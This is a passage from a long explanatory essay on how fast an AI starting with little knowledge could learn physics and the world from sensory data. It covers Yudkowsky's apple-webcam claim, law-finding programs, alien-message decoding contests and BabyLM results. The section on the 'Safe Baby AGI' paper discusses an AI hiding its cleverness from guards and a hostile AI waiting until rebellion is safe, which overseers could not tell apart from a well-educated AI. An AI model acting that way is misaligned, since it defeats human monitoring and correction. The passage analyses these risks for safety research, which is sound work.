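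Even if the mind guessed that masses attract, it would have many laws to choose from. The force might weaken with the square of the distance or the cube, or it might depend on some hidden property like electric charge. An apple that falls one metre gets closer to the Earth's centre by about one part in six million, so an inverse-square law and an inverse-cube law predict almost exactly the same fall. The ground might also push or pull everything with a constant force, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Einstein's route to general relativity began in 1907 with the observation that, in a small enough region, gravity and acceleration have the same effects. A mind that seriously considered the spaceship might therefore be closer to relativity than one that thought of Newton's law, but it would have reached the idea because the video fits both gravity and acceleration.

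The observations that favoured relativity over Newton's theory came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38, an early estimate). An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. The Sun also bends starlight that grazes it by 1.75 arcseconds. The blade of grass can't replace these measurements. Its bend shows that something pulls it down and something else holds it up, but the mind knows neither the density of the grass nor what makes it stiff.

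titotal then reveals that the two pictures in the post, an apple and a field of grass, are computer-generated. Neither program included Newtonian gravity or general relativity. A mind that has seen only pictures can't assume they come from a camera, and if somebody made them with a simulation, the simulation needs only enough physics to look right. This blocks the argument that apples might turn out to be impossible without relativity, because pictures of apples are clearly possible without it.

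The rebuttal succeeds against the version of the claim it addresses, since three frames wouldn't show that masses attract, let alone that they curve space and time. It is less decisive against the weaker claim that relativity would be one of the theories the mind took seriously. titotal also points out that no real AI would have so little to learn from, and doubts that anyone will be reassured by the limits of a mind that has seen only two frames.

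### How simple is the true theory?

Readers who defended Yudkowsky mostly argued about priors. Newton's law looks simpler to people because they learn it first and take flat space for granted. A mind that had explored geometry for the equivalent of many lifetimes might find curved spaces just as familiar. In suitable units, Einstein's field equations fit on one line,

G_μν = 8πT_μν

where the left-hand side describes the curvature of space and time and the right-hand side describes matter and energy. Each symbol stands for a good deal of mathematics, but a complete statement of Newton's theory would also have to define space, time and a force that acts instantly at a distance. If the two descriptions were about equally long, a prior that favours short descriptions would keep both theories in play.

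However, a program can simulate a falling apple with a single constant acceleration, using less code than either theory needs. The defenders answered that programs for solving equations are a poor guide to how simple the equations are. Physicists value some theories for their elegance even though calculating with them is extremely hard. But Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that gives shorter programs more weight, counts the whole program that produces the data, including any code needed to turn equations into predictions. It doesn't penalise slow programs, so the difficulty of calculating may be less of a disadvantage for relativity than it would be on a real computer. A constant acceleration still has the advantage of needing less code, and it predicts the apple's fall just as well.

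Another defence compares amounts of information. One reader guessed that a program stating general relativity, or the quantum theory of particles and forces, would take less than a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits). An uncompressed colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 50 million bits. If even a small fraction of those bits were relevant, they could provide many times the information needed to identify the laws. The estimate may be about right, but a theory needs more than a statement of the laws to predict an image.

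The missing part consists of bridge rules, which link the laws of a world to what an observer's own inputs would show. For the apple video, they have to say that there is a planet with apples on it, that a camera is pointing at one of them, how its lens and colour filters work, and in what order it writes out the pixels. The full cost of a theory is then

L(laws) + L(bridge rules) + L(corrections)

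where L is length in bits and the corrections cover everything in the data that the laws and bridge rules get wrong. In the debate over the apple, one commenter argued that the bridge rules would account for most of this total. AIXI, the ideal agent based on Solomonoff induction, might then favour worlds whose laws were more complicated than Newton's but whose bridge rules were simpler. Another thought that a megabyte of bridge rules would probably do, and that a gigabyte of video might plausibly be enough to find the basic laws.

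Both could be right, because the outcome depends on how varied the video is. Suppose that the true laws and their bridge rules take 8 million bits, and that a cruder theory, which treats each scene as coloured shapes moving, needs 50,000 more bits than the true one for every new scene. With one scene, the crude theory gives a far shorter description. After about 160 scenes, the true theory gives the shorter one, because its laws are stated only once. These figures are invented, but they suggest why three frames of one apple are such poor evidence. A gigabyte of film showing tides, magnets, flames and the night sky would be much more informative than a gigabyte of falling apples.

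Some defenders thought the light in the picture would reveal more than the fall. Water drops on the apple bend light, lenses separate colours slightly, and sunlight has a characteristic spectrum. A mind might use these clues to work out the laws of electromagnetism, and then special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time without gravity. But an ordinary camera reduces the whole spectrum to three numbers for each pixel, and the mind doesn't know which colours the filters let through, or even that light has a frequency. A photograph taken through a spectrograph, which spreads light out by frequency, would be a much better start.

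### Programs that find laws in data

Several programs have recovered physical laws from measurements, but their designers did much of the work before the search began. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University described a program that generated equations, then kept and recombined the ones that performed best. It looked for combinations of measurements that stayed constant while a system moved, and it found conservation laws for oscillating weights and for a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another. Schmidt and Lipson didn't give it the laws of mechanics, but they had chosen heavy apparatus so that air resistance hardly mattered, converted the motion into a few positions and speeds, and told the program to look for constant quantities. One critic on LessWrong compared results of this kind to supplying 89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis and admiring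 the machine for finding the last. Yudkowsky agreed that the experiment didn't support the claim about the webcam.

Tailin Wu and Max Tegmark's "AI Physicist" (2019) observed a particle crossing invented two-dimensional worlds in which different regions had different forces. It learned a separate theory for each region, simplified the theories, and stored them for use in later worlds. Wu and Tegmark supplied the particle's coordinates and built in the assumption that a complicated world divides into parts with simple laws. Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Tegmark later came closer to the webcam by starting from simulated video, some of it deliberately distorted. Their program found coordinates in which the motion looked simple and then searched for equations. The designers built in a preference for simple motion and supplied videos in which an object moved under a simple force.

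AI-Newton, a system from Peking University described in 2025, invents some of its own concepts. From noisy data on 46 simulated experiments with objects such as balls and springs, it constructed quantities that served as mass and energy, and it rediscovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. Its designers chose experiments that isolated the relevant effects, and they gave it the positions of objects they had already identified. A mind with a webcam would have to find the objects and think of the experiments itself.

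Language models raise another difficulty because they were trained on physics textbooks. *NewtonBench* (2025) deals with this by altering known laws, for instance changing an exponent, and letting a model run virtual experiments to discover the altered version. The leading models of the time found many of the simpler laws but did worse when the systems were complicated or the measurements noisy. They still had a large advantage over a blank mind, because each task named the relevant quantities and the altered law usually resembled a real one.

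A system can predict its data well without finding the short law behind it. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict them well. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that best described them differed from one set of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for the orbits it knew. This result comes from one network trained in one way, so it doesn't show what a superintelligence would do.

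### Decoding an unknown file

A mind has to discover that its input is a picture before it can look for laws in it. Arithmetic sometimes helps, as with the Arecibo message, which astronomers beamed into space in 1974. Its 1,679 bits form an image 23 pixels wide and 73 tall. As Science News' *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* explains, the image looks like a random mess at other widths. Its designers chose 23 and 73 because both are prime, so the only other way to factorise 1,679 is 1 × 1,679, which would make the image a single line. Without such a clue, a mind can try different widths and see which makes neighbouring pixels most alike, since most pictures change gradually from one point to the next.

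In 2022, *Contest: An Alien Message* gave members of LessWrong a single binary file and two weeks to find the process that had generated it, to test whether limited reasoners could do anything like what the physicists in Yudkowsky's story do. The members solved it in two days. One participant tried reading the file as 2,095 numbers in a standard computer format, and others noticed that some numbers were half of earlier ones or appeared in pairs with opposite signs. The winning program starts with a list of three numbers, 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and repeatedly takes numbers from it. If either of the next two has an absolute value greater than 2, the program halves the first and adds the result to the end of the list. Otherwise it adds their product plus 1, and then their difference in both directions.

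The contest is evidence that people can find a simple hidden rule quickly. But the solvers knew the standard format for numbers, which no alien would use, and several complained that this made it too easy. The file also contained every number that the process had produced, whereas a camera records only a small part of its surroundings. A follow-up, *Challenge*, used a program of similar length that took nearly ten minutes to run. Its author would have been "shocked if anyone solved this one", and intended it partly to show that working out even a fairly simple program from its output is very hard for people.

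Another test, *Eavesdropping on Aliens*, came from a sceptic who doubted that anyone could decode arbitrary binary files. The file contained about 16.8 million bits, supposedly from an accidental alien broadcast. A participant, Mateon1, opened it in an image editor, tried different widths, and within an hour and a half recognised a crystal of bismuth, a metal that forms stepped, iridescent shapes. By the next morning Mateon1 had worked out the header, the error-checking bits and the pattern of colour filters, and an image search had found a larger, slightly cropped copy of the stock photograph. The sceptic admitted having made a mistake, because anyone who could see even a rough picture had already done the hard part.

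Mateon1 needed background knowledge to succeed, including how cameras arrange their colour filters, what errors image compression introduces, how transmitted data is checked for errors, and what bismuth looks like. A mind that had never seen an image could have found the grid and the relation between neighbouring cells, but it couldn't have recognised the crystal.

The experiment also tested a prediction that the best way to compress such a file would be to model the objects and light in the scene and then correct the model's errors. If so, compressing the data well would require understanding the world that produced it. The best general-purpose program reduced the original file to 760,584 bytes. Using everything known about the format reduced it to 712,439, only about 6 per cent less, and Mateon1 said the result contained no useful representation of the crystal. Random noise that the sceptic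 had added accounted for 465,255 of the remaining bytes. A single noisy photograph can therefore contain millions of bits and still give a mind very little reason to form a theory of crystals, light and space.

### Physics from old books

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing machines on discoveries that people have already made. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala (2026) calls this the Einstein Test. It would give an AI only what was known in 1911 and test whether it could derive general relativity. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a version from February 2026 with a cut-off of 1901, in which the AI would have to reproduce Einstein's 1905 papers without hints.

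Either version would supply far more than three frames. By 1911 physicists had the laws of electromagnetism, special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and precise measurements of Mercury's orbit. Einstein had also published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Success would show that a machine could make a great scientific advance from the evidence people had at the time, but not that it could do so without that evidence. The earlier cut-off is harder for a reason unrelated to intelligence, because a machine limited to 1901 would lack the measurements that Philipp Lenard published in 1902 and Einstein drew on in his 1905 paper on light.

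Researchers have begun to build language models that could be used for tests of this kind. A group led from the University of Zurich trained one called Ranke-4B from scratch on about 80 billion tokens, or fragments of words, from historical texts, and the training text for one version stops at 1913. The group built it mainly to study how people of the period wrote and thought. Ranke-4B is small, with four billion parameters, and leading models learn from trillions of tokens, so a failure to discover relativity would be weak evidence about what a stronger learner could do with the same books. A success would need careful checking, because a modern preface or a wrongly dated scan could contain the answer. The text also supplies a language, a mathematical education and the results of thousands of experiments, all of which a brain in a box would lack.

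### What no amount of intelligence could work out

Even a mind that knew all the laws of physics couldn't use them to predict everything. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that every collision between billiard balls multiplies an error in their positions by ten. If a mind starts with an error of δ and its forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, it can predict about

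n = log₁₀(Δ/δ)

collisions. With an initial error of a thousandth of a millimetre, the forecast will be wrong by the radius of a ball before the fifth collision. Measuring 10,000 times more precisely, to about the width of an atom, gains only four more. Quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurement, and on these assumptions it would end the forecast at around 15 collisions however good the instruments were.

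In a 2023 report for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argued that chaos limits what even a superintelligence could predict. The limit applies to details more than to averages. Anyone can predict that July in London will probably be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast the weather there on a particular day next year. Knowing the laws of physics is also not enough to know particular facts. Astronomers can work out the size of a planet around another star from the light it blocks, but they could not work out from physics where its islands are. Similarly, a mind that had deduced gravity from a film of an apple would still not know who had dropped it or whether that person could be bribed.

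Intelligence alone isn't enough to decipher some data. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that if somebody encrypts a message with a secret random key as long as the message and uses the key only once, the result reveals nothing about the message except its maximum length. Every message of that length is equally likely to produce the same encrypted text, so even infinite computing power wouldn't help a reader who lacks the key.

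Chaos is less of an obstacle to a mind that can keep observing and acting. A player who could look at the table after every collision and nudge the balls wouldn't have to predict 15 collisions in advance, because each look would make the accumulated error small again.

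## How fast could an ignorant mind learn through senses?

An ignorant mind with good senses might become dangerous within weeks or might need decades, and nobody has yet built a machine that would show which. People take about 20 years to reach adult competence. One researcher guesses that a machine starting with equally little knowledge could do it in a couple of weeks. How much of the sensory data is useful, how well the machine learns from it, and whether it can choose what to observe probably matter more than the total amount of data.

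### Turing's child machine

The plan of building an ignorant machine and then educating it goes back to the beginnings of AI. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing (1950) guessed that a program able to pass for a person in a typed conversation would need no more than about 10^9 bits of storage, half as much as the Encyclopaedia Britannica. At the rate he was writing code, 60 people could write that much in 50 years if they threw nothing away. He suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind instead, and then teaching it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that this would make it easy to program. If the first child machine learned badly, the experimenter could try another. This process would resemble evolution but go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often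 think of a way to correct it.

Turing also saw that a narrow input channel would slow teaching. If a teacher can communicate only by rewards and punishments, the pupil gets at most about one bit from each. Turing imagined a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" is a blow. The poem has 40 lines, or roughly 1,200 characters, and English carries about one bit per character, so even a perfect guesser would need about 1,200 answers, about 600 of them blows. Turing concluded that the machine needs another channel, such as a language in which the teacher can give it orders and facts, but doesn't need every human sense. He cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, to show that education can work if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

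### The case for a safe infancy

In 2015, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang based a safety argument on the child machine in *Safe Baby AGI*. They argue that any practical general AI will start with little knowledge and only the resources its developers give it. It can't acquire knowledge instantly, and while it is still a baby, it can't charm its guards or hide how clever it is. Even the boldest forecasts, they say, don't have an AI go from harmless to catastrophic in a single step. They conclude that developers can watch it grow, stop whenever they are uncomfortable, and use the harmless period to teach it peaceful ways of reaching its goals.

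The first step is hard to dispute if one counts from when learning begins, but how long the harmless period lasts is less clear. Bieger and colleagues themselves say it might end once the AI has both learned to read and gained access to the Internet, since it could then take in vast amounts of knowledge. They would prevent a sudden jump by withholding things like reading and Internet access. That could work in a laboratory, but an AI that can't read is of little use, so its developers would have a strong reason to move on to the next stage.

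Monitoring the machine may also be difficult. Developers can measure how much computing power a program uses and which other computers it contacts, but it is harder to tell what it has learned. Turing expected that a teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the pupil, especially late in its education, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. Dangerous knowledge also usually overlaps with useful knowledge. For example, a pupil studying how medicines work learns something about poisons.

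Slow progress at first may be a poor guide to what comes later. Turing compared minds to piles of uranium. In a small pile, the disturbance from each incoming neutron dies away, but in one above the critical size it multiplies. He thought most human minds were like the small pile, producing less than one new idea for each idea they received, while a few produced whole theories. He admitted that this analogy wasn't a convincing argument. If it holds, though, a machine could do very little for a long time and then start to progress quickly with little warning.

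The claim about education is the weakest of the four. A child and a kitten can grow up in the same house and hear the same English, but only the child will learn to speak it. The effects of upbringing depend on traits the learner already has, and human upbringing relies on the wish for company and approval. Bieger and colleagues mention a suggestion that AIs would need a drive towards cooperation, but they don't explain how to build one. They also argue that nobody can predict the long-term behaviour of an adaptive system, even with its complete source code. They use this argument against people who want a mathematical guarantee of safety before anyone builds the machine, but it is an equally strong reason to doubt that a good education would make an AI behave well.

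They also argue that an AI hostile to people might not think rebellion worth the risk. It would know that it makes mistakes, that a failed attempt could lead to its destruction, and that stronger AIs might exist. This is a reason to expect a cautious AI to wait, but its teachers would have trouble telling a waiting AI from one they had educated successfully.

### Byrnes's two-week childhood

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes expects somebody to discover a new kind of AI that learns as the human brain does. It would go from a random starting state to the level of a human adult in perhaps a couple of weeks of training. He expects the approach to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in at most about two years, with 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

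In Byrnes's forecast, an AI's ignorance gives people little protection, because he thinks of a general intelligence as something that doesn't know things but can work them out. If his imagined AI had never heard of cryptocurrency, it would spend a day reading about it and trying out the code. It thinks so fast that this day would give it the equivalent of months or years of thought, and it would then understand the subject better than any human expert.

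Byrnes argues for part of this. His main evidence is the human brain, which shows that a learning algorithm with these abilities can exist. The instructions for building the brain fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any further change to that design. He also argues that a learner that doesn't imitate people has to make most of its progress before its abilities impress anyone. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a good player and little more to pass it. Finally, he argues that a slow transition would need a bottleneck that lasts through years of research, and he can't see what it would be.

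He only asserts other parts. He says he won't argue in the essay for his belief that language models will never reach superintelligence, and he refers readers to another of his essays for a defense of the estimate of one gaming graphics card. He qualifies the figure of 0 to 30 person-years with "I dunno". He also doesn't claim to know when the new approach will arrive, though he tends to say in 5 to 25 years.

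Byrnes's numbers roughly fit together. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the new AI would take 2 × 10^22. Ten H100s, the data-centre chips he thinks researchers would actually use, can perform about 10^16 operations a second in total, so at full speed they would finish in 23 days. A gaming card running at 2 × 10^14 would take about three years, rather longer than the "many months" he allows for it. The gap is bigger in his comparison with childhood. Compressing 20 years into two weeks means learning about 520 times as fast as a person, but he assumes a speed-up of "100+-fold", which might mean ten weeks.

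The speed-up also requires the machine to gain experience faster than a person can, so Alexander Kruel's objection about slow feedback applies. Byrnes answers mostly that the machine could gain experience in parallel. A thousand copies could each talk to a different person for an hour and then pool what they had learned, gaining a thousand hours of conversation in one hour. The machine would still need a year to see how anyone behaves over a year, unless it could learn this from records.

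A long comment beneath the essay argues that the transition would be slower. The first version of any new approach will be inefficient, so somebody with a huge computing cluster should be able to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the early version with language models and imitation, which would make it useful sooner and the change more gradual. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress, since the commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years to develop. In Go, the commenter estimates that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much computation to get from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play.

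These objections seem strong against the figure of 30 person-years. They give less reason to think that a particular machine would stay harmless for long, because even gradual progress in the technology could eventually produce AIs that each learn within weeks.

### What sets the speed

A rough formula separates the causes of fast and slow learning. If a mind needs K bits of information about the world to carry out some plan, the time it takes to learn them is

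t = K / (B × u × e)

Here B is the bandwidth, the number of bits the mind's senses deliver each second. The useful share, u, is the fraction of those bits that carry new information about what it needs to know. Its sample efficiency, e, is here the fraction of that useful information it extracts.

If K is Turing's figure of 10^9 bits, a perfect learner with perfectly chosen data would need one second over a connection that carries 10^9 bits a second. If only a millionth of the incoming bits were both useful and absorbed, learning would take about 12 days. A mind that took in 10 useful bits a second for 16 hours a day would need almost five years. Nobody knows the true values of u and e for a future machine, but the example suggests that we can predict little from connection speed alone, because their product could vary by a factor of millions.

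A learner that can act can increase the useful share of what it senses. Suppose a machine must find a material's melting point, which lies somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it controls the heater, it can halve the range with each test and finish in ten tests. If it can only watch while somebody heats samples to random temperatures, it will need about 2,000 samples. Experiments can also distinguish causes from correlations. A barometer falls before rain, so a mind that could only watch might wonder whether the barometer causes the rain. If it had a hand, it could push the needle down and check whether rain followed.

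Action seems to matter for learning in young animals as well. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein placed pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other round in a basket, so the two saw much the same things. The kitten that walked learned to guide its movements by sight, but the passenger didn't until it could walk about in the light.

### A child's eyes and a library of text

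Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta, has used bandwidth to argue that language models learn from too little data of the wrong kind. By the age of four, he reckons, a child has been awake for 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. That makes

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

He compares this with the roughly 2 × 10^13 bytes of text used to train a large language model. By his figures, a small child has seen nearly six times as much data as the model was trained on.

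The 2-megabyte figure is reasonable but depends on where in the visual system one measures. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) estimates about 10^7 bits a second for one retina, which would be 2.5 megabytes a second for both eyes. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the capacity of one optic nerve at 100 megabits a second or less, and that of the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye at 1.6 gigabits a second.

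"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" estimates that human behaviour runs at only about 10 bits a second. A fast typist copying a manuscript produces two words a second, or ten characters, at about one bit per character. In blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions, people study the cube before putting on the blindfold and solving it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a record-holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, which is about 12 bits a second. The rate for reading is 28 to 45 bits a second. If a child absorbed 10 bits a second, it would take in 72 megabytes in 16,000 hours.

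| Where one measures | Data in 16,000 hours | Compared with 2 × 10^13 bytes of text |
|---|---|---|
| Cone cells of both eyes | 2.3 × 10^16 bytes | About 1,150 times as much |
| Both optic nerves at full capacity | 1.4 × 10^15 bytes | About 72 times as much |
| LeCun's 2 megabytes a second | 1.15 × 10^14 bytes | Nearly 6 times as much |
| Behaviour, at 10 bits a second | 7.2 × 10^7 bytes | About 1/280,000 as much |

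The last row slightly exaggerates the gap between the child and the model, because text is also repetitive. At one bit per character, the model's text shrinks to 2.5 × 10^12 bytes, still about 35,000 times the child's 72 megabytes. The comparison therefore supports either side, depending on whether one counts the information that reaches the eye or the information expressed in behaviour.

Neither number measures learning. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits count only what changes the result of a task, such as which key someone presses but not how hard. A brain might use far more data to learn how to see than ever shows in its typing. Zheng and Meister anticipate this objection and answer it with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' brains partly reorganised to suit lines covering about 40 degrees of orientation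 instead of the usual 180. Even if the adjustment was perfect, it amounts to log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

The calculation is right, but a learner may need a lot of data to gain a few bits. Estimating how often a biased coin lands heads to within one percentage point takes around 10,000 tosses, although the answer is one of about 100 values and fits in 7 bits. High bandwidth can therefore be useful even when nearly all the data is noise or repetition. LeCun may well be right that video contains things text lacks, but his total of 10^14 bytes doesn't show how much of that data a child needs.

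### Newly sighted children and newborn chicks

People who gain a sense late offer some evidence of how quickly a mind can learn to use it. In 1688 the Irish writer William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight if he suddenly became able to see. In 2011 Held and colleagues from a project that treats blind children in India tested this with five patients aged 8 to 17, within two days of surgery to give them sight. The patients compared pairs of shapes like toy building blocks. They could match one seen shape to another 92 per cent of the time, but they could pick out by eye a shape they had only felt just 58 per cent of the time, which is not much better than guessing. Three of them took the touch-to-sight test again later, and their scores rose sharply in as little as five days.

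A mind that knows about shapes therefore doesn't automatically know what they look like. It needs something like the bridge rules that link a theory to an observer's inputs, and these patients seem to have learned some of theirs within a week. But only sight was new to them. They already had years of experience with solid objects, a language, and hands to check what they saw.

Newborn chicks come closer to the blank mind. They can walk on their first day and need no parents, so experimenters can control everything they see. Justin Wood hatched chicks in the dark and kept each one for a week in a chamber where the only object was a shape on a screen, turning through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chicks usually stayed near that shape rather than an unfamiliar one, even when they saw it from 11 ranges of viewpoint that were new to them. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using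 Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists other abilities that chicks develop when reared with a single object, including separating an object from its background and remembering one that is out of sight.

In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) trained neural networks on a simulation of what the chicks had seen. They built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual chick around it, and recorded 80,000 small images at ten a second, or about two and a quarter hours of experience. The networks were vision transformers, which are reputed to need enormous amounts of data. They were trained without labels, by adjusting them to represent images from the same 300 milliseconds in similar ways, on the principle that images seen so close together usually show the same thing. On the recognition test, the networks did as well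 as the chicks or better.

The match between the networks and the chicks is only partial. To read out a network's answers, the researchers added a simple classifier and trained it on labelled images of both test objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. The chicks got no labels, and before the test they had seen only one object from one range. The networks also went through their images 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations, while a chick awake for 12 hours a day sees about 3 million images in a week at the same rate. The experiment does support the claim that a general learning method, with no built-in knowledge of objects or space, can form useful visual features from a few hours in a room with very little to see, but recognising an object from every side does not by itself make a learner dangerous.

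### Language on a child's ration of words

Learning a language is a harder test, and machines have done worse at it. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that children can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train models on far fewer words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese, and limits this year's two standard tracks to 100 million and 10 million words. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) compares the larger limit to what a person might encounter in the first 13 years of life.

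*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best entries from the first three years with related models. The usual test gives a model two sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and checks whether it assigns the correct one a higher probability. The best model scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million, while individual people score close to 90. On the rarer constructions that linguists argue about, a model trained on 10 million words scored only 65 per cent, and models of this kind hardly beat chance at forming questions. Children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

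The models had some help that children don't get. They usually trained on the same text several times, and the current rules allow up to ten. A third of the best model's text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model. Children get other help, because they can see what people are talking about and can reply.

Grammar is also easier to learn from text than facts about the world. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports results for four models trained under this year's rules on only 100 million words of text, roughly as much language as a child receives. The models learned a good deal of grammar, but they scored between 52 and 55 per cent on a test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing would give 50. On a test of tracking what is in a set of boxes as somebody moves things around, they scored 16 to 22 per cent, where guessing would give 20.

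Some of the ability to learn quickly may come from data. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) considered testing models by giving them instructions and examples in a prompt, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn that way. They cite earlier work in which the necessary mechanism appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Such a machine would learn poorly for a long time and then begin to learn from a few examples, which is a problem for anyone counting on its early learning to be slow and easy to observe.

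The same point complicates comparisons with adults. A teenager learns to drive in about 30 hours, but *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes this as fine-tuning after roughly two decades of earlier training. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years and suspects that developers have mainly found more and better data. If so, a machine that started without knowledge would need a long period of early learning under today's methods. Byrnes could accept all this evidence because he expects the danger to come from a different method, but he can't yet point to a machine that uses it.

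### What the genome supplies

No animal is a blank learner, because evolution has already done some of the learning. But the human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of 2 bits each, so it can hold at most about 775 megabytes, far too little to specify every connection in an adult brain. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives an upper bound for the brain's storage based on 10^14 connections with about 5 bits in each, roughly 80,000 times the genome's capacity. Most of the detail must come from experience or chance, as Byrnes's argument requires.

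But 775 megabytes is more than ten times the 72 megabytes that a four-year-old would have absorbed at 10 bits a second, and six times what Turing thought an adult conversation required. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, and nobody knows how much of the rest counts as knowledge. Even a little inherited knowledge could help a lot if it directed the learner's attention. Wood's chicks, for example, inherited a tendency to stay close to the first conspicuous object they saw, and without it they might have had no reason to study a shape on a screen.

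For language, the dispute goes back to Noam Chomsky, who argued in the 1960s that the sentences a child hears are consistent with infinitely many grammars. Since children reliably arrive at the right one, he concluded that they must be born with constraints specific to language. Some researchers have said that language models refute him. Bazin and colleagues disagree, because models trained on a realistic amount of text don't reach human performance, but they don't think this proves Chomsky right. Byrnes argues that brains don't learn by imitation as language models do, citing deaf children in Nicaragua who created a grammatical sign language without one to copy. Followers of Chomsky cite the same children as evidence of an inborn capacity for grammar, which would mean that the children didn't start from nothing.

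Designers can give a machine the equivalent of a genetic inheritance. Turing compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. A learner with well-chosen assumptions about objects, space and causes would need less data than one without them, but it would then have some prior knowledge, and its designers would have to know which assumptions to include. Byrnes hopes that nobody soon finds the brain's version of this inheritance. The size of the genome suggests that it is compact, but a short program can be very hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce this one.

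### Learning without human data

Several well-funded groups are now trying to build agents that learn mainly from their own experience. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, set out the programme in a 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argued that systems trained on human data can't go far beyond what people already know, and that good human data is running out. Future agents would learn from long streams of experience, acting on the world and observing the results. Their rewards would depend less on people's opinions of their answers and more on measurable effects, such as a heart rate or an exam score.

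Silver left Google DeepMind and started a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error to obtain more reward. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, Europe's largest seed investment, at a valuation of $5 billion. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply the computing power for what Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls "superlearners". Three of the six new co-founders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which reached the top level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar, the team's best-known success in a complicated world, didn't start from a blank mind, because it began by imitating recorded human games.

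A smaller company, Induction Labs, has tested whether a model can choose what it learns from. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that a model trained on experience it had discovered for itself did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of command-line computer tasks held out of training. This gives some support to the idea that a learner can raise the useful share of its data by exploring. A command line is also an unusually good place to explore, because the computer responds to almost every command within moments and the learner can repeat a failed attempt as often as it likes.

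Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge would therefore always be approximate and need continual correction. If they are right, a machine couldn't learn everything it needed in a sped-up simulation. It would have to learn partly in the real world, at the speed at which things happen there, unless it could read about what people had already learned.

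## Is human power due to brains or to accumulated knowledge?

Human power depends on both brains and accumulated knowledge. Chimpanzees have built no civilisation, so the human brain must make a large difference. But people have existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time they had no farms, writing or engines, so the brain can't be the whole explanation. In the debate about the brain in a box, sceptics tend to stress how little one person achieves without other people's knowledge, while those who fear the machine tend to reply that humanity as a whole built up its knowledge without a teacher.

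### Chollet's argument

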